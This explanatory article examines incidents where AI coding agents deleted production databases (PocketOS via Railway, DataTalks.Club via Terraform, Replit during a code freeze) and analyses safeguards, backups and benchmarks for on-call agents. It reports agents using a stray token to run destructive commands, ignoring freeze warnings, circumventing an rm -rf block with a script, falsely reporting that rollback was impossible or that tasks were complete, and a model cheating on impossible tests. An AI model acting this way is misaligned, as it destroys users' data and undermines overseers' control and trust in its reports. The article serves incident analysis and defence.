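Crane says that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. In a February 2026 copy of its documentation, Railway says that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" but not where they are stored. Either way, one command made both the data and the backups unavailable to PocketOS. About a year earlier, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, another customer, tlonny, had asked Railway for a way to protect backups from a volume wipe. tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about one day wiping the production volume by mistake.

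With a separate daily backup, the agent would still have taken PocketOS down, but the company would have lost at most a day of bookings. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives a script that exports the whole Postgres database every night and stores the file elsewhere. Railway also announced point-in-time recovery in May 2026, three weeks after the incident. This feature continuously copies the database's record of changes to separate storage, so a customer can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks.

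Separate storage still isn't enough if the same token can reach it. The guide's main example puts the nightly copies in a storage area in the customer's Railway project. An account token permits every API action its owner may take, across all the owner's projects, so an agent with PocketOS's token could presumably have deleted those copies too. Railway mentions storage with another provider as an alternative, which is safer as long as the credential for it isn't in another file on the same computer.

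### Why the rules in the prompt didn't bind the agent

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor adds its own in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor places before the conversation. Crane says both safeguards failed. One rule that the agent later quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that records versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover deleting a Railway volume. An engineer would still have understood that it applied to databases even more than to code.

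Better wording would have helped, but no wording can make a rule block a command. The model receives the rules as text, along with the task, the files it has opened and the error messages, and generates the next command from all of this. A rule makes some commands less likely, but unless someone has built a separate check, nothing compares the command with the rule before it runs. Railway received an operation and a valid token, but never PocketOS's rules.

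In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, an instruction reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Given programming tasks that were impossible to solve, the model cheated in 50% of cases with minimal instructions and in 23% when the prompt told it to report impossible tasks instead. The system card also describes a case closer to PocketOS, in which the model set a variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED` so that it could use an internal tool in an unsupported way.

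Small failure rates also add up. If a rule fails with probability q each time the agent has an opportunity to do something destructive, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n opportunities is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that q is one in a thousand. After 1,000 opportunities, P is about 63%. A company with many agents may reach that number quickly, but if the token doesn't permit deletion, every attempt to delete fails.

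Newer models seem to fail less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this later model failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions on production systems, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. This lowers q, which helps, but it doesn't change the formula.

Crane reaches a similar conclusion, calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". He is right to want the limits in the API and the token system, because a limit in one tool, such as a ban on deletions through an MCP server, doesn't cover commands sent another way. Prisma, which makes database software, writes in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* that its program refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. This limit is enforced, but it wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent, which sent its request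 straight to Railway with `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. Railway's own MCP server has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue", but an agent that finds an old token in a file doesn't have to use that server.

### What the "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it answered that it had guessed only staging would be affected, hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession and calls it "the agent on the record". Much of the press coverage quoted the answer.

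The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers a question about its motives as it answers any other, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. It doesn't look up a stored motive. This conversation presumably contained the rules, the delete command and a question that implied blame, so an apology that goes through the rules one by one was a likely continuation, whatever led the model to produce the command.

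Chatbots will even apologise for things that never happened. When accused in AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* of having urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, ChatGPT apologised, although no such conversation had taken place. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be sceptical of the details of the PocketOS case because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

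Parts of the confession can be checked against the project's settings, which would show whether the quoted rules were there, and Railway's records, which would show which environment the volume belonged to. The session log would be better evidence of what led to the command, since it would include each file the agent opened and any reasoning it wrote before the deletion. Crane's post includes the command and the confession but not those earlier steps. The agent may well have mistaken the production volume for a staging one, as it said. But a team that accepts the confession as the explanation will probably respond by writing a stricter rule, and the rules PocketOS already had did not prevent the deletion.

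### The customer's share of the blame

Many readers blamed PocketOS. In the forum thread about Railway's backups, one customer wrote that others should be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the incident in part on a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, PocketOS made no such decision, because it had put the agent to work in staging. But it left a production token on the computer the agent was using, which gave the agent access to production anyway.

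PocketOS is most clearly at fault for its backups. Railway's documentation stated the limitation in one plain sentence. A business whose customers can't work without its data also needs a recent copy that its host can't delete. A mistaken click, a hacked account or a billing dispute could have caused the same loss without any AI.

The blame for the token is more evenly divided. Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do, and that nothing warned him when he created it. Railway did state on its reference page that such tokens give access to all of a customer's resources and shouldn't be shared. But Railway admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and Railway offered no ordinary token that could only change addresses. The missing delay was Railway's mistake alone. Customers had reason to expect a delay, since Railway had announced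 the grace period eight months earlier and the dashboard already had it.

The companies that supply the agent can be responsible in a way that the agent itself can't. Crane accuses Cursor of advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that didn't work, though he doesn't say in his post which of Cursor's approval settings were on. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed the model's tendency to pick up stray tokens more than two months earlier, but in a long technical document that few small companies would read.

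PocketOS could have moved the token and made separate backups without waiting for any vendor. Railway now advises customers to practise restoring a backup and to record how long it took and how old the copy was. If PocketOS had practised recovering from the loss of the whole volume, it would probably have learned before April 24 that its newest usable copy was months old.

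## DataTalks.Club and Replit: commands run without review

On the night of February 26, 2026, two months before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the production servers, network and database behind DataTalks.Club while their owner watched. DataTalks.Club runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Seven months earlier, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build apps by chatting with an AI, had deleted an app's database and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it.

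Both agents were building or moving software rather than answering alerts, but the lessons apply well to on-call agents, which also clean up stray servers and restore data.

### How a cleanup deleted the course platform

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, managed its infrastructure alone. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives a timeline of the night, and a later interview with him, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds details. He was moving a second project's website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the same description because sharing a network would save $5 to $10 a month.

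Terraform records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He noticed the number, but he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent was already carrying out the plan. He stopped it partway.

Duplicate resources now existed alongside the live system. Grigorev told the agent to list the new resources, delete only those and leave production alone. The agent started deleting them with the AWS command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old laptop and pointed the agent to the copy so it could tell old resources from new. The agent unpacked the copy into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't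 notice.

The agent then switched to `terraform destroy`, explaining that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This would have been right with the state file from earlier that evening, but the old one was in place, so the command deleted the course platform.

Grigorev's two accounts differ slightly about what he did. In the post he writes that he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers agreeing to its suggestion. The difference matters little, because in that mode the agent could proceed without his answer.

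Terraform could delete the live database because the agent had put the real production state file in the folder where it was cleaning up. Terraform can't delete a database that isn't in its state file. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but the missing state file only caused the duplicates.

### The missing backups

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev stayed calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The event log listed the latest one, but he couldn't open it. AWS support later told him the deletion request had covered the backups too.

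Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill to reach AWS staff. They answered in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. AWS made it available 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev used it to rebuild the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

In the interview, Grigorev complains that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups, but this depends on the options in the deletion request. AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) announced that customers could keep automated backups after deleting a database. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) announced a setting that would have helped more. While it is on, AWS rejects any request to delete the database, whether the request comes from the website, the command line or the API.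 Terraform uses the API, so the setting would have blocked this deletion.

Grigorev's data survived because AWS staff were able to recover the deleted database. AWS tells customers only that such recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after deletion.

### What a reviewer sees in a Terraform plan

The state file links each entry in the written description to the ID of a real object. HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, explains in *Purpose of Terraform State* that early prototypes used labels on the cloud resources instead, but some resources can't carry labels. By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where someone runs it, which is why Grigorev's was still on an old laptop.

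The command `terraform plan` compares the description and the state file with the live resources recorded in that file, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. It is a dry run, so it doesn't make those changes. `terraform apply` carries them out. `terraform destroy` is `apply` in a mode that deletes every resource recorded in the state file and, as HashiCorp notes in a tutorial, nothing outside it. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends it for temporary test systems and says people typically won't want to use it on long-lived production ones.

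A hypothetical theatre sells tickets through a live system made of a network (`net-1`), a server (`web-1`) and a database (`db-1`). An engineer runs Terraform on a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform starts building a second copy of the whole system. The engineer stops it after it has created a network (`net-2`) and a server (`web-2`). The new state file lists only those two. Then an agent overwrites it with the old state file.

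| State file in the folder | What `terraform destroy` deletes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The new laptop's | `net-2`, `web-2` | The live ticket system |
| The old laptop's | `net-1`, `web-1`, `db-1` | Two useless duplicates |

The command is identical in both cases. Much of the plan looks the same too, because Terraform names objects after their entries in the description, so the live server and its duplicate both appear as `aws_instance.web`. If the agent summarises the job as "removing the leftover network and server", the engineer has no reason to object. Shortened, the plan for the old state file reads:

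```
aws_vpc.main            will be destroyed   (id: net-1)
aws_instance.web        will be destroyed   (id: web-1)
aws_db_instance.tickets will be destroyed   (id: db-1)

Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 3 to destroy.
```

An engineer who expects two deletions sees three. One is a database, although the interrupted run never created one, and the IDs belong to the live system. Grigorev's plan would have been much longer, but it would have included the course platform's database. He had already caught one error that evening just by noticing how many resources Terraform wanted to create.

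### Approving a command and reviewing a plan

Two prompts could have interrupted the deletion, and Grigorev's setup skipped both. Claude Code normally asks before running such a command. Terraform normally shows its plan and asks for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes the command that caused the deletion as "auto-approve", an option that skips confirmation. HashiCorp warns in *terraform apply command* that the option also applies to deletions.

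Claude Code's permission prompt probably wouldn't have saved the database, because it is for approving a command, and Grigorev already knew which command the agent was about to run and thought it looked logical. Terraform's confirmation prompt is more useful because it appears after Terraform shows the planned changes, but an agent with terminal access can enter "yes" itself.

It is safer for the agent to save the plan to a file, and for an engineer to read it with `terraform show` and then apply that file. A saved plan contains the final list of actions, so swapping the state file afterwards cannot add deletions. However, Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for approval, so the agent must not hold a credential that can apply plans to production. Otherwise, it could apply its own plan before anyone had read it.

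Grigorev adopted much the same procedure. The agent is no longer allowed to run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and runs every destructive action himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, so that it remains available when he changes laptops, and gave the new project its own Terraform setup, as Claude Code had suggested.

Reviewers can miss destructive changes in a plan. Few people will carefully read a list of a hundred resources at midnight, and a later section covers reviewers who approve without checking. They can also underestimate the damage from a change they do notice. A plan shows the deletion of a database as one entry, and a tired reader can easily overlook the settings in that entry that determine whether the backups are deleted too.

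### Replit's false report about the rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent more than a week building an app with Replit's agent. By SaaStr's count, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text in the prompt, like PocketOS's safety rules. The app's test and live versions also shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

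The Stack doubts that the app was really a production system, since Lemkin had built it quickly to test Replit, and notes that he never published his full prompts. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, used the word "production" when he confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack reports that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that included database changes. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, says it kept a history of every change, including deletions, typically for up to seven days, and could rebuild the database as it was at any moment in that period.

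SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion, but there is a simpler explanation for the false claim about the rollback. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. Without it, the model could only produce a plausible answer, and in many systems a deleted database can't be recovered. NDTV reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, which missing documentation wouldn't explain. Outsiders can't judge that accusation without the full session log.

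The rollback still worked, but Lemkin could have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent's false report until Neon's history ran out. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

### What Replit changed

Replit's most important change was to give each app separate development and production databases. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, this was in beta shortly after the incident, and Replit planned to release it to all users within weeks. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the production database.

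Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and added Plan Mode, in which the agent discusses work without changing code, according to an announcement excerpted by PulseAugur. SaaStr thinks this still doesn't amount to an enforceable code freeze.

The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, Replit removes the same column from the production database when the user next publishes the app. Replit first warns of changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a copy of production and waits for approval. This is a form of plan review, and it protects only users who read the warning.

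Restoring a project's entire state on Replit now takes more than the one click Masad promised. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. Production data needs a separate restore to a chosen point in time. Replit's *Data recovery* says that customers on the Core plan have seven days of history for this.

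### Checking an agent's report

Grigorev also relied on his agent's reports that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. He later said he introduced the old state file because he thought the cleanup was finished, and that he could have checked.

Sometimes an agent does check its work, but with a check that can't detect the failure. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and ran the move commands, which destroyed the files one by one. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. That folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed, but listing the new folder would have exposed the failure.

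Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt the repair, because it would work from the same false account of what had happened. Likewise, in incident response, an agent that wrongly reports a successful restart may base its next actions on that report.

A useful check must give a different result if the agent's report is wrong, and its evidence should come from somewhere other than the agent. Grigorev now runs such a check on his backups. Every night at about 3 a.m., a program restores the latest backup to a new database and counts the rows in one table. The count fails if the backup is missing or won't restore, but a partly empty backup could still pass unless the program compares the count with the previous night's. After a mitigation, the equivalent check is to look at the error rate customers experience, as Google's AI Operator does when it rechecks the alert.

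### Which commands can run automatically

Automatic execution saves a lot of time. Grigorev doesn't want to give up agents, because the same work would have taken him "forever manually". During an incident, waiting for approval prolongs the outage, and an engineer who has approved twenty harmless queries is less likely to read the next one.

Spacelift's *How to Use Terraform Apply with -Auto-Approve Flag* recommends automatic approval for teams that have already reviewed a change in the written description and want to deploy it quickly. That works if the review covers everything that determines the outcome. But at DataTalks.Club, the platform could be deleted without changing the description. The agent had only replaced the state file, so a colleague reviewing the description would have found nothing wrong. HashiCorp also advises teams that use automatic approval to make sure nobody can change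 their infrastructure outside Terraform, which Grigorev's agent had just been doing.

Reversibility is a better basis for deciding what to automate. An action is reversible if the operators can restore the previous condition in a time they can afford, using something the action itself can't destroy. One reasonable division is:

| Action | What it takes to reverse | Who should run it |
|---|---|---|
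| Read logs, make a plan | Nothing | The agent |
| Restart one service | Nothing, after brief downtime | The agent, with a limit on repeats |
| Change a setting or undo a release | Restoring the old setting or release | The agent, if it has saved the old version |
| Create servers | Deleting them | The agent, up to a small number |
| Delete a database that has protected backups | Downtime, and the loss of recent data | The agent, after a person has reviewed the plan |
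| Delete a database and its backups | Impossible | A person |
| Email customers | Impossible once they have read it | A person |

The same command can belong in different rows at different companies. Grigorev could have made his database much harder to lose by setting up deletion protection and independent backups. At Columbia University, DAPLab (2026) is trying to make more actions reversible with StateFork, software that takes snapshots of an agent's working environment and restores them. This would help if an agent ruined files inside that environment, but it wouldn't bring back a database the agent had deleted at AWS.

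Reversing an action can also be more dangerous than taking it. Creating duplicate servers did DataTalks.Club little harm, but cleaning them up required deletions, which destroyed the platform. A team that lets an agent add servers during a traffic surge should therefore review the removal of those servers separately.

As at PocketOS, blocking one way to delete data leaves others open. Grigorev recounts a second-hand anecdote in which a user blocked `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead. He concludes that an agent shouldn't have any access to a production database.

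He considers separate AWS accounts for testing and production excessive for one person, so he keeps both in one account and exports a copy of the database every night. This is a defensible compromise for a free course platform. An agent could take the site down again, but the students' work should survive as long as the agent's credential can't also delete the exported copies.

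## Anthropic's on-call engineers: acting on a wrong diagnosis

Narrow permissions, delayed deletion and plan reviews limit what an agent can destroy, but they do much less to prevent an action that is permitted, easy to undo and wrong for the incident. For example, few reviewers would object to adding servers on safety grounds. But if something other than a lack of capacity is causing the failure, customers keep waiting while the team works on the wrong problem.

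In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie described using Claude during real incidents at Anthropic. He works on the team that keeps Claude running and was previously an SRE at Google. Claude investigated and advised, and people decided what to do, which is L1 on Google's scale. Palcuie reports that Claude kept repeating a wrong diagnosis and that an experienced engineer kept catching it. He reports no outage that Claude's advice made worse. He says Claude can't take over the on-call rotation, and points out that his team is still hiring.

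### A burst of errors on New Year's Eve

On December 31, 2025, internal server errors were rising on Claude Opus 4.5, and Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate. He had already written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and a second file, shared across the company, listed the main data tables.

Claude queried the last hour of errors and found that the code for processing images was crashing. That code had been live for weeks without anyone hitting the bug, so Claude opened some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had been sending them since that evening. Claude then looked for other accounts created in the same period and found roughly 4,000 that used the same email template and provider. The other 3,800 had sent nothing since December 28. Claude concluded that this was fraud and told Palcuie to stop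 looking at the errors.

Palcuie says he would have filed a bug for another team and wouldn't have paged the account-abuse specialists on New Year's Eve. He doesn't report what those specialists found, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for 4,000 accounts made from one template. Claude's advice to ignore the errors went a little too far, because code that crashes on 22 images needs fixing no matter who sends them.

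Palcuie divides incident response into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Claude's repeated mistake was in orienting. Palcuie considers language models superhuman at observing. In another incident, a colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training used Claude to find the line of code behind a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

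### Why a lost cache looks like a rush of customers

The mistake concerned the key-value (KV) cache. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, and uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. These don't change as the text grows, so a server can compute them once and keep them in memory as the KV cache.

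This saves an enormous amount of work. Take a prompt of 9,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Without a cache, the server would process 9,000 tokens to write the first token of the answer, 9,001 to write the second, and 9,999 to write the last:

9,000 + 9,001 + … + 9,999 = 9,499,500

With a cache, the server processes the 9,000 prompt tokens once, a step called prefill, and then processes one new token at a time, for a total of 9,999 tokens.

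Palcuie says the cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. If a server loses the cache partway through an answer, it has to prefill the prompt and the unfinished answer again before it can continue. Suppose customers send 1,000 new prompts a minute, and a fault wipes the caches of 1,000 unfinished answers. The servers then have to run 2,000 prefills in the next minute. Nobody has reserved computing power for the extra 1,000, so requests start to fail even though customers are sending no more prompts than before.

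Palcuie showed a graph of requests and errors during such an incident. (The transcript has "filter requests", probably a mishearing of "prefill requests".) Requests roughly double just as the errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time he asked Claude about this graph, it answered that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers.

It was a reasonable first guess, because a real rush of customers could produce the same two lines. So could a retry storm, in which requests fail for some other reason and customers' software sends them again. Other measurements can distinguish the three causes:

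| Cause | Different prompts from customers | Prefills | Stored caches | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush of customers | Double | Double | Normal | Add servers |
| Lost cache | Unchanged | Double | Drop suddenly | Restore the cache and fix what broke it |
| Retry storm | Unchanged, but many arrive twice | Double | Normal | Slow the retries and fix the first error |

Claude mistook a correlation for a cause. The lost cache caused both the extra prefills and the errors, so they rose together. An investigator who looks only at prefills and errors can't tell which row applies. On New Year's Eve, Claude had kept running queries until it found something that narrowed the possibilities, but here it settled on the first explanation that fitted the graph. Palcuie has seen this outage so often that he thinks of the cache immediately, but he expects that a new colleague would believe Claude.

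More servers would help a little after a cache loss, because they would share the extra prefills. But they take time to start, and they don't repair whatever destroyed the cache. Caches may also refill as the servers work through the extra prefills, so the errors can stop by themselves. If an agent had added servers ten minutes earlier, its wrong diagnosis would then look right, and the incident record would describe a capacity problem that extra servers had solved. Checking the error rate after a mitigation shows whether the service has recovered, but can't confirm the diagnosis.

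### What a written correction can fix

Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. The corrections didn't last because a model doesn't normally learn from its conversations. Each new session starts with the same trained model and whatever text the user supplies. The usual remedy is to put the correction in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. Palcuie says Claude then understands this situation but will still confuse correlation and causation "in the other 99 situations".

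Such a note only tells the agent to check the cache when prefills and errors rise together. Suppose a nightly backup slows a database the following week, and open connections rise along with errors. An agent that blames the connections is making the same mistake, but nothing in the note matches what it sees. A broader note, such as "don't mistake correlation for causation", applies to every incident but doesn't tell the agent which measurement to fetch.

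Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, tested general warnings of this kind. They used OpenRCA, a collection of 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online marketplace. For each failure, an agent searches telemetry for the faulty component, the reason it failed and when the failure started. The agent mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9% of 1,675 runs across five models. For 70 of the bank tasks, the researchers then added a description of the common mistakes to the prompt and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same errors of interpretation. They tested this only on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so newer models may respond better.

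Specific notes do carry over to similar systems. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave a model an agent's attempts on one installation of the marketplace, along with the correct answers, and had it write rules for which measurements point to which fault. They then gave the rules to an agent on a second installation with the same layout and kinds of fault. The share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. With rules that a model wrote without seeing any incident data, the share rose only to 19.2%. A file of notes is therefore worth keeping, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps with a kind of fault nobody has written about.

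Gopal and Krishnan also found tentative evidence that a common rule of thumb, favouring whichever anomaly started first, does harm. Their agent's instructions included this rule as one criterion in a five-step procedure. When they deleted it, the agent solved a net eight more cases. They report this result only descriptively because it may be due to chance. Still, the rule could mislead an agent because the first visible anomaly is often just the first symptom that was being measured.

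### Anthropic's agent for build and test failures

Another Anthropic team has put Claude on call more formally. *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes an agent that responds first when CI/CD fails. CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) is the automated system that builds, tests and releases code. A failure mostly delays Anthropic's own engineers, so a wrong diagnosis usually does less harm than it would in Palcuie's job.

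At ten one evening, a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests of a new service weren't running. Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off without a new release. Someone had turned the flag on that morning. Claude said it was safe to turn off, and the colleague turned it off. Three minutes later, Claude reported that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

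The agent has its own service account, so the logs record its actions separately from an engineer's. Several copies of Claude search the logs, metrics and code history in parallel, and another combines their findings into a report. The first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases the first report names the cause within four minutes. Anthropic publishes these speed figures but no accuracy figure for the agent, and concedes that it "doesn't always get it right the first time".

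Most of the agent's fixes are code changes that the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. The engineer can question the diagnosis before deploying the fix, for example by asking whether the change would have prevented the failure. If the diagnosis is wrong, the team loses some time but production stays as it was.

A separate agent has more freedom. It uses feature flags to release new features to a small share of traffic, then automatically raises or lowers that share as it watches for problems. Malhotra says it runs "with my permissions", the arrangement behind the Kiro outage at Amazon. Changing a flag is much safer than rebuilding an environment, because the change is gradual and someone can quickly reverse it. However, the article mentions no limit that confines the agent to flags. If there is none, the agent can change anything Malhotra's account can.

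The first agent can also cause harm by doing nothing, since it decides whether an alert can wait until morning. To illustrate a rule the agent might follow, Anthropic suggests paging the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes, unless a deployment is under way. An agent that followed this rule literally would let the engineer sleep through a bad release, because a bad release often causes its first errors during the deployment. Employees can still report a problem themselves.

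The agent's memory needs more care than the article describes. After each incident, Claude adds the cause and the fix to a file called `lessons.md`, which it reads before every new investigation. Anthropic says Claude does this automatically and doesn't mention anyone reviewing the entries. Palcuie is stricter about incident reports. He finds Claude good at assembling a timeline but too quick to settle on a single cause, and says he has seen "a loss of truth" when unreviewed reports spread through a company. His team tells Claude to mark anything uncertain as a task for a person, and treats a report as unofficial until someone has resolved every task. Without a similar review of `lessons.md`, a cache loss that Claude recorded as a capacity problem would become evidence for the same wrong diagnosis next time.

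### How often agents find the right cause

Results from published tests vary widely, depending mainly on the task. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 tasks about failures in Kubernetes systems. In each task, the agent gets a snapshot of a failing system, including its alerts, logs, metrics and traces. It can explore the snapshot with text commands for up to 100 turns, and must then name the objects that caused the failure. Each model attempts every task three times.

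An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is

score = true causes named ÷ all objects named

In one public task, a network rule blocks an application's front end. An agent that names only the rule scores 1. If it also names the front end, which is a symptom, it scores 0.5, and if it names only the front end, it scores 0.

The best model scored 47% when the benchmark launched in May 2026. In a late-November copy of Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. Because the benchmark deducts points for extra names, GPT-5.6 Sol must have found all the causes in at least 56.2% of its attempts, but it sometimes also named objects that weren't causes. Longer investigations didn't help in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns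 and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate too long tend to add symptoms to their answers.

In January 2025, the best agent on OpenRCA got 11.34% of cases fully right, according to Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025). A year later, Kim and colleagues ran five models with the same basic agent and got scores between 3.9% and 12.5%. The strongest published results that Gopal and Krishnan found are from RCAFlow, which solved 34% of the marketplace cases, 40% of the bank's and 47% of the telecom company's. RCAFlow had a file of written troubleshooting knowledge, and without it solved only 10% to 16%. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a score the site did not measure itself. None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

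Resolve AI's own model, SRE-1, solved 38.8% in a test on 49 difficult live incidents at real companies, with five runs on each. Before training, it solved 6.9%. Resolve AI also says that customers report "up to 95%" accuracy from its complete product, but that figure covers different incidents and doesn't come from the company's own test. A team that buys the product for its hardest alerts should expect accuracy closer to 38.8% from any single investigation.

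Models score much higher on *RCA Bench*, a test from another vendor, Edge Delta. In each of its 36 scenarios, the agent has to find the code change that broke production, without being misled by a harmless release seconds before the failure. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon found it every time, and several other models succeeded in over 97% of attempts. This is good evidence that current models don't simply attribute a failure to whatever happened last. But the agent starts with the information that one of the listed changes caused the failure. Palcuie's cache incident was harder because the true explanation wasn't on the graph.

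### What the tests leave out

Agents on call start with less information than agents in tests. OpenRCA gives the agent the right half-hour of data, and Gopal and Krishnan's agent was also told whether to look for one cause or two. An on-call engineer starts with neither piece of information. Palcuie makes the same criticism of tests with neatly packaged problems.

The tests may also underrate agents. Traversal, a company that sells diagnostic agents, argues in *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* that some cases lack the evidence needed to reach the official answer. An agent might then give a sensible diagnosis and still score zero. Traversal has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a fair reason not to assume that an agent scoring 35% on OpenRCA would be right 35% of the time in production.

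ITBench-AA and OpenRCA give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". On call, an agent that answers "I don't know" wakes an engineer, while a confident wrong answer may start a repair. Two agents with the same score could therefore pose very different risks.

An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis by luck. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Lyu (2026) tested eleven models on 754 reproducible failures in two applications, and the best accuracy was 78% in one and 68% in the other. In about three cases out of ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a similar finding from OpenRCA's successor. At the approval gate, an engineer can't check a diagnosis against evidence that the agent never gathered.

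Published scores may also count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, although an on-call team isn't told which attempt was right. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their system solved 66.3% of 86 tasks in AIOpsLab, another test of operations agents, in at least one of five attempts. A version with a specially trained model averaged 42.9% in single attempts on 63 of those tasks.

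Most of these tests check only the diagnosis. C and Yashwanth, in *Executable Ground Truth*, also ran the agent's repair to see whether the failure disappeared. Three of their six models passed all five incidents, but five is a very small sample. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed the research up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence on reading and diagnosis but much less on agents that make changes. A team therefore can't use these tests to predict how much damage a wrong diagnosis will do, because that depends on what the agent does next.

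### From wrong diagnoses to worsened incidents

Suppose that a company's agent carries out N automatic mitigations a month, diagnoses a share a of the incidents correctly, and does harm with a share h of the actions based on a wrong diagnosis. If correct diagnoses never lead to harm, the number of incidents it makes worse is

H = N × (1 − a) × h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent carries out 200 mitigations a month, diagnoses 85% of the incidents correctly, and takes a harmful action after one in ten wrong diagnoses. It gets 30 diagnoses wrong and makes three incidents worse each month. At 97% accuracy, it gets six wrong and makes 0.6 incidents worse, or about one every seven weeks. But if the higher accuracy leads the company to allow 1,000 automatic mitigations a month, the agent will again make three incidents worse each month.

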